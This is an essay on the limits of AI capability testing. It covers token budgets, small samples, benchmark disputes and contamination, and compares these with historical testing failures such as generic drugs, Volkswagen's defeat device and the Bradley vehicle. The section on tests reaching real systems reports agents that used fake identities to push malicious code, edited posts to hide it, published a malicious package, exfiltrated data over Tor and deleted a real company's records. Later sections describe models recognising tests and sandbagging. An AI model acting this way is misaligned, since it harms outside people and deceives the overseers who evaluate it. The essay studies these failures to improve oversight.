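Each of these attempts was limited to 100 million tokens. UK AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The range has no defenders, no software that detects intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers made sure that a route to the end exists. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

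Failures need the same careful interpretation. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News* reported that a newer version completed the range in May.

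A model's success on a task is firmer evidence about its abilities than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluation results as a lower bound, because a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much, while one that fails might succeed with better elicitation. How far that bound applies to other tasks is uncertain.

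The "20 hours" figure is a looser comparison with human experts than it sounds. It is an estimate of one expert's working time, and an expert would presumably finish the job more reliably than three times in ten. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that at April's prices and success rates a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. That is a fair objection to the claim that hackers were already obsolete, but it is a weaker guide to the danger, because an attacker can start many copies of a model at once and the cost changes quickly. At three successes in ten, each success takes 3.3 attempts on average, whereas by July the strongest models needed about 1.5.

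### What ten attempts can and cannot show

If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time therefore has about an 18 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about an 87 percent chance in a hundred.

If a model succeeds at an attack in only 2 percent of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will usually miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. UK AISI's March tests cost about $10 per attempt on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the attacker would spend about $500 for each success. Repeated attempts would work less well against a real company, because failures may alert the defenders, who then close the hole.

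By the same formula, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of one in five. Even a model with a 26 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.05. Statisticians call 26 percent the 95 percent upper bound, because any higher rate would make ten straight failures less likely than one in twenty. With no success in a hundred attempts, the upper bound falls to 3 percent.

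Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 finished it once. If Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 10 percent, it would still have a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Their average progress, 16 and 17 steps, suggests that the two were about equally good, though only Kimi K3 counts as having "solved" the range. Mythos Preview's three successes are compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested soon afterwards, finished the range twice in ten attempts, too small a difference to rank the two models. A gap as large as one success against seven, however, would rarely occur by chance between equally good models.

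Scores on the shorter tasks also vary. Digital Watch reports a success rate on expert tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The institute had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73 percent, so that model's score changed by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

More attempts reduce only part of this uncertainty. A hundred attempts at The Last Ones would give a good estimate of how often a model breaks into that network, but not of how well it would do on others. Testers need many test networks to estimate that, and realistic ones are expensive to build.

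### Why cheap tests understate ability

Until late 2025, testers could limit the number of tokens a model used with little effect on its score, because most models got stuck early and kept failing when given more. In the March study, UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that this was no longer true of hacking. They ran models released up to November 2025 with far higher token limits than usual. About 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

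AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, extended the finding to software engineering, mathematics and academic questions. The institute plotted scores against the compute budget instead of reporting one score at a single budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A token cap affects the longest tasks most. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed budget therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts long ones off. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network.

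Caps also make progress look slower. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. On its narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget. The institute had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every three months.

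A larger token budget and repeated attempts compound each other's effect on a model's chance of success. In its March study, UK AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then rise from 40 to 97 percent. A government that saw only the 2-million-token test could reasonably conclude that the danger was some way off.

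More computing does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The gains seem to be largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. The link between how long a task takes a human and how many tokens a model needs is supported only for hacking and software tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and likewise warn that a low score may reflect the test's computing budget rather than the model's ability.

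Testing with a very large token budget could exaggerate the immediate threat if few attackers would pay that much. But tokens get cheaper, and a published curve of results by budget lets readers pick the budget they consider realistic. UK AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result. It has also released a program that ends a test early once the estimate is precise, which saves money for the uncertain cases.

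### CAISI's test of a Chinese model

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The developer's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and had committed to them in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which the Chinese model did worst.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
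|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |

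CAISI combined these scores into one number using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The probability of success depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds on any given task were about 14 times better. On a task where DeepSeek succeeded half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI also compared the Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models and found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

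Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, that three benchmarks produce most of the gap: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, the two models are at most seven points apart. Each of the three has a weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark, and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, is CAISI's own and unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public rankings. Because CAISI weighted the five fields equally, these three of the nine benchmarks carried about half the total weight.

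A good reply to this objection is that the mathematics tests could hardly separate the models, because both scored above 95 percent on all three, and that a developer can train for a public test. One would expect a real gap to appear on harder, less familiar tests. Still, the conclusion depends on the results that outsiders are least able to verify, and the estimate of eight months is less certain than a single number implies. Brand and Lambert point to an index from the research group Epoch AI, which applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks and puts the gap at three to seven months.

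They also argue that CAISI's simple scaffold, with a fixed token budget, understates what models can do. Developers train their models to work in richer coding tools, which CAISI did not use. The budget was also small by UK AISI's standards. On its hacking and PortBench tests, CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens, a measure that counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a discount. That is at most 50 million ordinary tokens, and usually far fewer. But the low budgets held back both countries' models. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. If the stronger model in CAISI's comparison also gains more, a larger budget could widen the gap.

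CAISI addressed some of the usual complaints about openness in its July report on GLM-5.2. The 21-page report described the scaffold, the budgets, the statistical error and the state of the safeguards. It placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. Testing can be quick. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, though the results went unpublished for months.

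### NIST's unpublished test data

On 24 July 2026 NIST opened the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on questions their developers have never seen, so the developers cannot have trained the models on them. According to NIST (2026), data providers volunteer a dataset that nobody else can obtain, with a task to perform on it, and model providers volunteer models for testing. NIST scores every model in the same way and publishes the results by name, with a measure of uncertainty. The data provider learns which model is best at its task without running a test, and the developer sees how its model compares with rivals.

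The platform opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the tasks, which require models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. They resemble the old Bureau's checks on whether a product does its job, and none measures the kind of danger that CAISI and UK AISI look for. NIST also states that a result is not an endorsement, a disclaimer the Bureau's staff would have recognised. It intends to grow the platform to hundreds of tasks as its capacity and the number of volunteers allow, but has set no dates.

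Secret test data protects a test only while it stays secret. NIST treats the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. A tester that runs a model on its own computers can keep the questions to itself. When a tester uses the developer's service to test a closed model, the developer receives the questions, even if it promises not to keep them. CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 is called "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks.

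A test can also be narrow even when its questions are unpublished. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because the platform so far has only a few datasets and tasks. A hospital that saw a model do well on NIST's genomics images would still have to test the model on its own images.

### When a test reaches real systems

A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack, and in 2026 several models tried to hack targets outside the exercise. In one case, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

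In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. This was a problem for measurement as well as safety, because calculations based on repeated attempts are valid only if one run cannot help the next.

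No agent broke out of the sandbox. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute's general security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the institute had not monitored the agents themselves as they worked, and the first of these actions had occurred up to three days earlier.

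In a different kind of failure, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and that 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real.

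The incidents took a long time to discover. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests that had also been online. The fourth happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI's models had left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to reports cited in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

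The testers' share of the blame depends partly on which safeguard is considered. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and at first it called them closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and continued the task. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the target was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that a test is not isolated from real systems.

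UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had resumed most of its work by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and a new review of how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time and check that each task can be solved within its rules. Anthropic set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and gave METR wide access to investigate. Limiting internet access makes the tests less realistic, because most real attackers have it.

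The testers have also rebuilt the incidents as simulations, in which a model can misbehave without hurting anyone. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. UK AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than the company's earlier models. The lower figures for Anthropic's newer models may not mean that they are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the drop came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

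## When the tested product differs from the one in use

A test can follow its protocol and still mislead people about the product they use. The maker may submit something other than what it sells, the product may behave differently during the test, or the test may be easier than real use. American officials encountered these problems with generic drugs, diesel cars and an armoured vehicle, and AI testers now face versions of all three.

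### Brand-name drugs in generic capsules

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. A 1984 law let companies sell more of these copies in the United States without repeating the original clinical trials. Instead, a company had to show that its copy was bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. The company typically hired a laboratory to give both drugs to volunteers and measure the levels in their blood. It supplied the drug samples for these tests, and the FDA reviewed the results.

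SmithKline's blood-pressure drug Dyazide was hard to copy, but a copy could be lucrative. According to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), Bolar Pharmaceutical filled its own capsule shells with the contents of Dyazide capsules. The laboratory testing Bolar's product therefore compared Dyazide with itself. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals did the same as Bolar. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, reported that American sales of Dyazide fell from $320 million in 1987 to $153 million in 1988, after the copies reached the market.

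The fraud came to light through an investigation of bribery at the FDA. Mylan, a rival company, suspected that FDA reviewers were favouring its competitors and hired private detectives, whose evidence led to federal and congressional inquiries. In 1989 Vitarine admitted the substitution. That year the FDA also found a 1982 letter in which a contract laboratory, PharmaKinetics, told Bolar that its supposed copy of the psychiatric drug Mellaril appeared to be Mellaril itself. The laboratory's staff had noticed by looking at the tablets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. They refused to test the tablets, so Bolar sent others that looked like a genuine copy, and the FDA approved the drug.

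Inspections could fail too. Two Bolar executives switched samples at PharmaKinetics just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989, and a laboratory executive later pleaded guilty to allowing the switch, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*. The FDA had missed the original swaps because it reviewed the test data without examining the capsules tested.

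The agency responded by collecting more than 2,550 samples of the thirty most prescribed generics. Only 27, about 1 percent, failed, and *FDA Ensures Equivalence of Generic Drugs* (Yorke, 1995) reports that none of the defects endangered public health. The laboratory tests covered properties such as strength, purity and how well a pill dissolved. They did not repeat the blood measurements that Bolar and Vitarine had faked, so they were better evidence of careful manufacturing than of bioequivalence.

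From 1990 the FDA also inspected factories before approving their products. A later rule required firms to keep samples of the tested drugs for five years, and the agency planned to check some at random, as the Pink Sheet reported. Inspectors could then compare the pills volunteers had taken with those on sale. Stored samples are less useful when a laboratory invents its results. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes a later case in which about 100 drugs had been approved partly on the basis of unreliable tests by a Houston laboratory.

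### Cars that recognised the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory. The driver follows a schedule of speeds that the agency publishes in its regulations, and the main schedule lasts 1,874 seconds. A fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what the test will involve. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software switched the emission controls fully on.

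The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned the research that exposed this. It wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, so it chose cars built for the stricter American market. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). In 2013 the university's engineers put portable instruments in three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them around California. They also had the Volkswagens tested on rollers at the state regulator's laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the cars' output of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, with the legal limit.

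| Car | On the road | On the laboratory's rollers |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | About a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The engineers who tested the cars identified them only by letter and warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles. Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. Volkswagen engineers admitted the deception to California's regulators in September 2015. The company had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

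The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars, Volkswagen had not disclosed its cheating software, though the law required it to, and the agency relied on its standard test schedules. The last reason matters most, because more tests of the same type would have found nothing. Volkswagen already had to test its customers' cars after 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The EPA itself tested a few dozen used cars a year, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Neither programme revealed a problem. Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear warning sign, but the EPA had pursued manufacturers, including Volkswagen, over similar devices since 1973.

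A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA sent manufacturers a one-page letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*. In it, Bunker (2015) wrote that the agency could now test any vehicle on any driving pattern that might reasonably occur in normal use, and that manufacturers had to supply production vehicles on request. The EPA kept the standard driving schedules and added variations, new schedules and road tests. By January 2017, the extra screening had led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in its diesel engines.

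The European Union, whose system had also missed the fraud, made road tests part of its approval process. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* describes a further reform that requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it newly registers, with a fifth of the checks covering emissions. A country that registers three million cars a year would have to make only 75 checks. Even a few checks can work against this type of fraud, because every car of a model runs the same software, so one Passat on a public road was enough to raise suspicion about all of them.

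### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley is a tracked US Army vehicle that carries infantry, fuel and ammunition into battle. In 1984 the Pentagon began a programme of firing Soviet weapons at fully loaded American vehicles and aircraft. Until then it had relied mostly on computer models to estimate what a hit would do. According to *Live Fire Testing* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the models for armoured vehicles were still based on trials that ended in 1959.

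The Army's first series of Bradley tests caused a dispute about where to aim. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who monitored the tests for the Pentagon, reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He also warned that stored ammunition would be a major hazard to the crew. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the test conditions had made the vehicle look less vulnerable than it was, and that the Army had not estimated combat casualties.

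The Army had a practical reason to choose its shots, since test vehicles were scarce and expensive and a hit on the ammunition could destroy one at once. GAO described the wider argument about aiming as a conflict between efficiency and freedom from bias. Engineers can learn more from each vehicle if they choose the shots, but the average result is then a poor guide to an average hit in battle. GAO also found that the samples were generally too small for reliable statistics. Even so, tests on fully loaded vehicles had already produced several results nobody had predicted.

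Live-fire tests also measure only part of what determines whether a vehicle survives a battle. In a GAO example, an enemy has a 40 percent chance of engaging the vehicle, a 70 percent chance of then hitting it, and a 50 percent chance of destroying it with that hit. The overall chance of destruction is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14 percent, and the live-fire test measures only the last factor. UK AISI's simulated company networks have a similar limit, because the model starts with a foothold and the tests don't measure whether it could gain one.

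The Army and the Pentagon could not agree on the next series of tests, and the Army suspended the series. Congress then settled part of the argument in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1987. A new weapon system covered by the law could not go beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon had completed realistic survivability tests. Testers had to fire munitions the system was likely to meet in combat, and load it with all the flammable and explosive materials it would normally carry. The Secretary of Defense could waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

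A separate section ordered more tests of the Bradley itself. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) reported that the Army's improvements by then included extra armour, liners to protect the crew from flying fragments, and changes to fuel and ammunition storage.

### Models that change after the test

In AI, the closest equivalent of a swapped capsule is a different checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at some point in training. Pre-release testers often receive an unfinished one. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI published findings from tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Giving testers an early version is usually innocent, but somebody has to check whether the results still hold for the model on sale.

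A developer can also submit a version that performs better than the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. It took second place. The public version was added later and ranked 32nd. Unlike Bolar, Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have overestimated the public version.

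Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can change a product that customers are already using. On 25 April 2025, after running its own tests, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. A developer can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by changing its standing instructions, tools or classifiers. A government test result from March may therefore not apply to the service offered under the same name in May.

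Test conditions can also mislead. An easy test made the Bradley look safer, but a model with dangerous abilities may look safer when the test is too hard, for example because the model is given too little computing power.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then repeat an answer from its training data instead of working one out. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of a certain type when it hasn't seen them before, but 30 percent of the test's questions were in its training data and it can reproduce all of those answers. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. This can happen without any cheating, because the questions may have been in a forum post that the developer never noticed.

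Testers can estimate the effect by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty. The data company Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time showed little drop. Scores may also fall because the new questions are harder.

Leaked questions may also have affected CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, in which two of the three widest gaps were on tests with unpublished or restricted questions. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether they did. The training data might show it, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models.

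### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise one particular test, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Their training data includes a great deal about AI evaluations, and they can detect signs that a situation is artificial. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite its initial precautions, an AI agent running on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

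A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. But Anthropic's readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals linked such recognition to changed behavior in 43 percent of transcripts from simulated situations. How far this distorts a result depends on how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations that it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43 percent of runs, testers will measure a rate of 5.7 percent, a little over half the true rate. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, they will measure 0.5 percent, a twentieth of the true rate. That gap is comparable to the one between the Jetta's legal limit and its emissions on the road.

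A model that suspects it is being tested may think nothing is at stake and behave worse than it would in ordinary use. During UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated when they were real people, and it attacked them. The measured rate of bad behaviour could therefore be too high as well as too low. Testers do not yet know which way a model's suspicions skew a given result, unlike with Volkswagen's software, which always erred in the company's favour.

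A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. In December 2025 UK AISI published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting it. One team prepared a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Researchers had trained those models to underperform, so the exercise tested the detection methods, not how often ordinary models sandbag. But its result means a low score on a dangerous ability is weak reassurance if there is any reason to suspect that the model is holding back.

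### Which remedies carry over

The most direct protection against a special sample is to buy the product on the open market without telling the maker. With an open-weight model, a tester can download the public file and check that it is identical to the one tested. With a closed model, a government could open an ordinary account and repeat some of its earlier tests. The government would need an agreement or a law protecting such accounts, because a developer may well suspend an account that repeatedly asks for help with hacking. The classifiers would also block many of the requests, so the results would reflect the service more than the model.

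To compare the models themselves, testers need something like the FDA's stored pills. The developer would keep the tested checkpoint in working order for a fixed period and let testers run it beside the current version. If the old version succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time and the new one 40 percent, testers need about 350 attempts with each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the $10 per attempt that UK AISI paid in its March 2026 tests, that would cost about $7,000, which is affordable for a few important tasks but not for every small update.

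Surprise tests transfer less well from vehicles to AI. Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" driving schedules, or schedules that regulators refresh periodically, which defeat software that looks for a known pattern. But a language model can respond to any sign that a scenario is artificial, including one the testers have not noticed, so a new scenario must also resemble real work. Records of how people use the models would be the best material, but developers hold those records, and they contain private conversations. Greater realism can also be dangerous, as UK AISI learned when it gave hacking agents access to the internet. Still, the EPA's decision to keep its old schedules and add varied ones is worth copying. Fixed tasks let an evaluator compare this year's models with last year's, and varied tasks show whether the fixed ones are still informative.

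Secret questions work well against leaks if testers replace them as they become known, but less well against developers who learn from their scores. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers never see how a test weights different skills, but they revise their guesses after each round of results and shift their investment accordingly. Testers can slow this by limiting how often developers may submit models and by publishing less detail. Secrecy doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, since it can do so without having seen the questions.

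A definition of a realistic test like the one in the live-fire law would be harder to write for AI. The Bradley's combat load was well known, but the tools and computing budget a capable attacker would give a model change within months, so a list in a statute would soon be out of date. A law could instead require testers to publish the set-up they used and explain why a real attacker could not easily do better.

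To monitor models after release, governments would need developers to tell them about significant updates and let them test again. CAISI's agreements already provide for tests after release, but the published terms do not specify which changes should prompt one. Governments would also need information about real use, the equivalent of driving on the road for cars, and only developers can see most of it. Anthropic found attacks by one of its models on outside systems months afterwards, when it searched its own records. Governments could require developers to search their records regularly and report the results, much as car manufacturers must test their customers' cars. But Volkswagen carried out its required tests for years without reporting a problem, so governments would also have to choose and run some of the checks themselves.

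## Testers paid or chosen by the company under test

Few governments have enough staff to test everything they want tested. Many let the company under test pay for the testing, choose the tester, or use its own employees, as Volkswagen did when it tested its customers' cars. AI developers now bring in outside evaluators on some of the same terms. How much this compromises a result depends on the kind of influence the company has.

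### How a company can influence its tester

Paying a tester gives a company influence if it can withhold the money when it dislikes the findings. A laboratory that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A legally required fee that every applicant pays regardless of the result does not reward the tester for passing a product.

Letting a company choose its tester can distort results even if every tester is honest. Suppose a maker sends a flawed product to five laboratories that use different methods, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. The maker can then mislead customers by publishing only the passing certificate.

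Evaluators who refuse a developer's money often accept free use of its models. A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget, so a developer that decides how much free use to give also limits what the test can find.

A tester may hope to be hired or bought by the company it tests. Goodfire, a firm that studies the internals of AI models, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Government testers who might later work for a developer face a similar temptation.

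Under delegated authority, the company's employees make findings on the government's behalf while the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

### Drug review fees

In the late 1980s the FDA took more than two years to approve a typical new drug, largely because it had too few reviewers. Drug companies had resisted paying fees because they expected Congress to cut the agency's tax funding by the same amount. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because it required the fees to supplement that funding, and the FDA promised to meet deadlines in return.

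Congress must renew the system every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with industry associations over how much the fees should raise and what the agency will do with the money, and they also consult patients' and consumers' groups. Congress then writes the revenue target into law, and the FDA adjusts it each year for inflation and workload. A fifth of the target comes from application fees and the rest from annual fees on approved products. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to file an application with clinical data and about $442,000 for each approved product.

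For most new active substances, the FDA aims to approve or reject 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. The target for urgent applications is six months.

Fees of all kinds now supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs. The GAO found in 2002 that the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

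The effect on safety is less clear. The GAO also found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of drugs from the eight years before the Act and 3.5 percent of drugs from the eight years after it, a difference of very few drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the three researchers corrected some errors but maintained that the pattern was real.

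Faster approval also helps patients who would otherwise have waited. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew, a figure that attributes all of that harm to the Act. Their estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market but turned out to be less safe or less useful than the FDA had thought.

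If the deadlines caused harm, Congress could have caused the same harm by imposing them without fees. Defenders of the system usually argue that the fees pay for staff and do not buy outcomes. An applicant owes the fee before it knows the decision, the money goes to the FDA rather than the reviewer, and a company that dislikes the decision cannot take its drug to a rival agency. This is a good defence against the charge that individual companies buy approvals, but a weaker one against the charge that the industry as a whole has influence. The FDA would have to dismiss many reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse, and the industry helps write the terms of each renewal.

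Those terms have affected what the agency examines. For the first ten years, the fees paid for the quick decisions the industry wanted, but the FDA could not spend them on looking for harm in approved drugs. That work, which was less welcome to the industry, had to compete for tax money. Congress relaxed the rule in 2002 and dropped the remaining time limit in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

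### Boeing employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. For decades it appointed and supervised individual engineers at the manufacturers, who checked some of the work on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA authorised a unit of the company instead. Boeing chose the unit's members, who reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

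An aircraft programme has dozens of certification plans, each setting out how the manufacturer will show that part of the design meets the rules. Early in the 737 MAX programme, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

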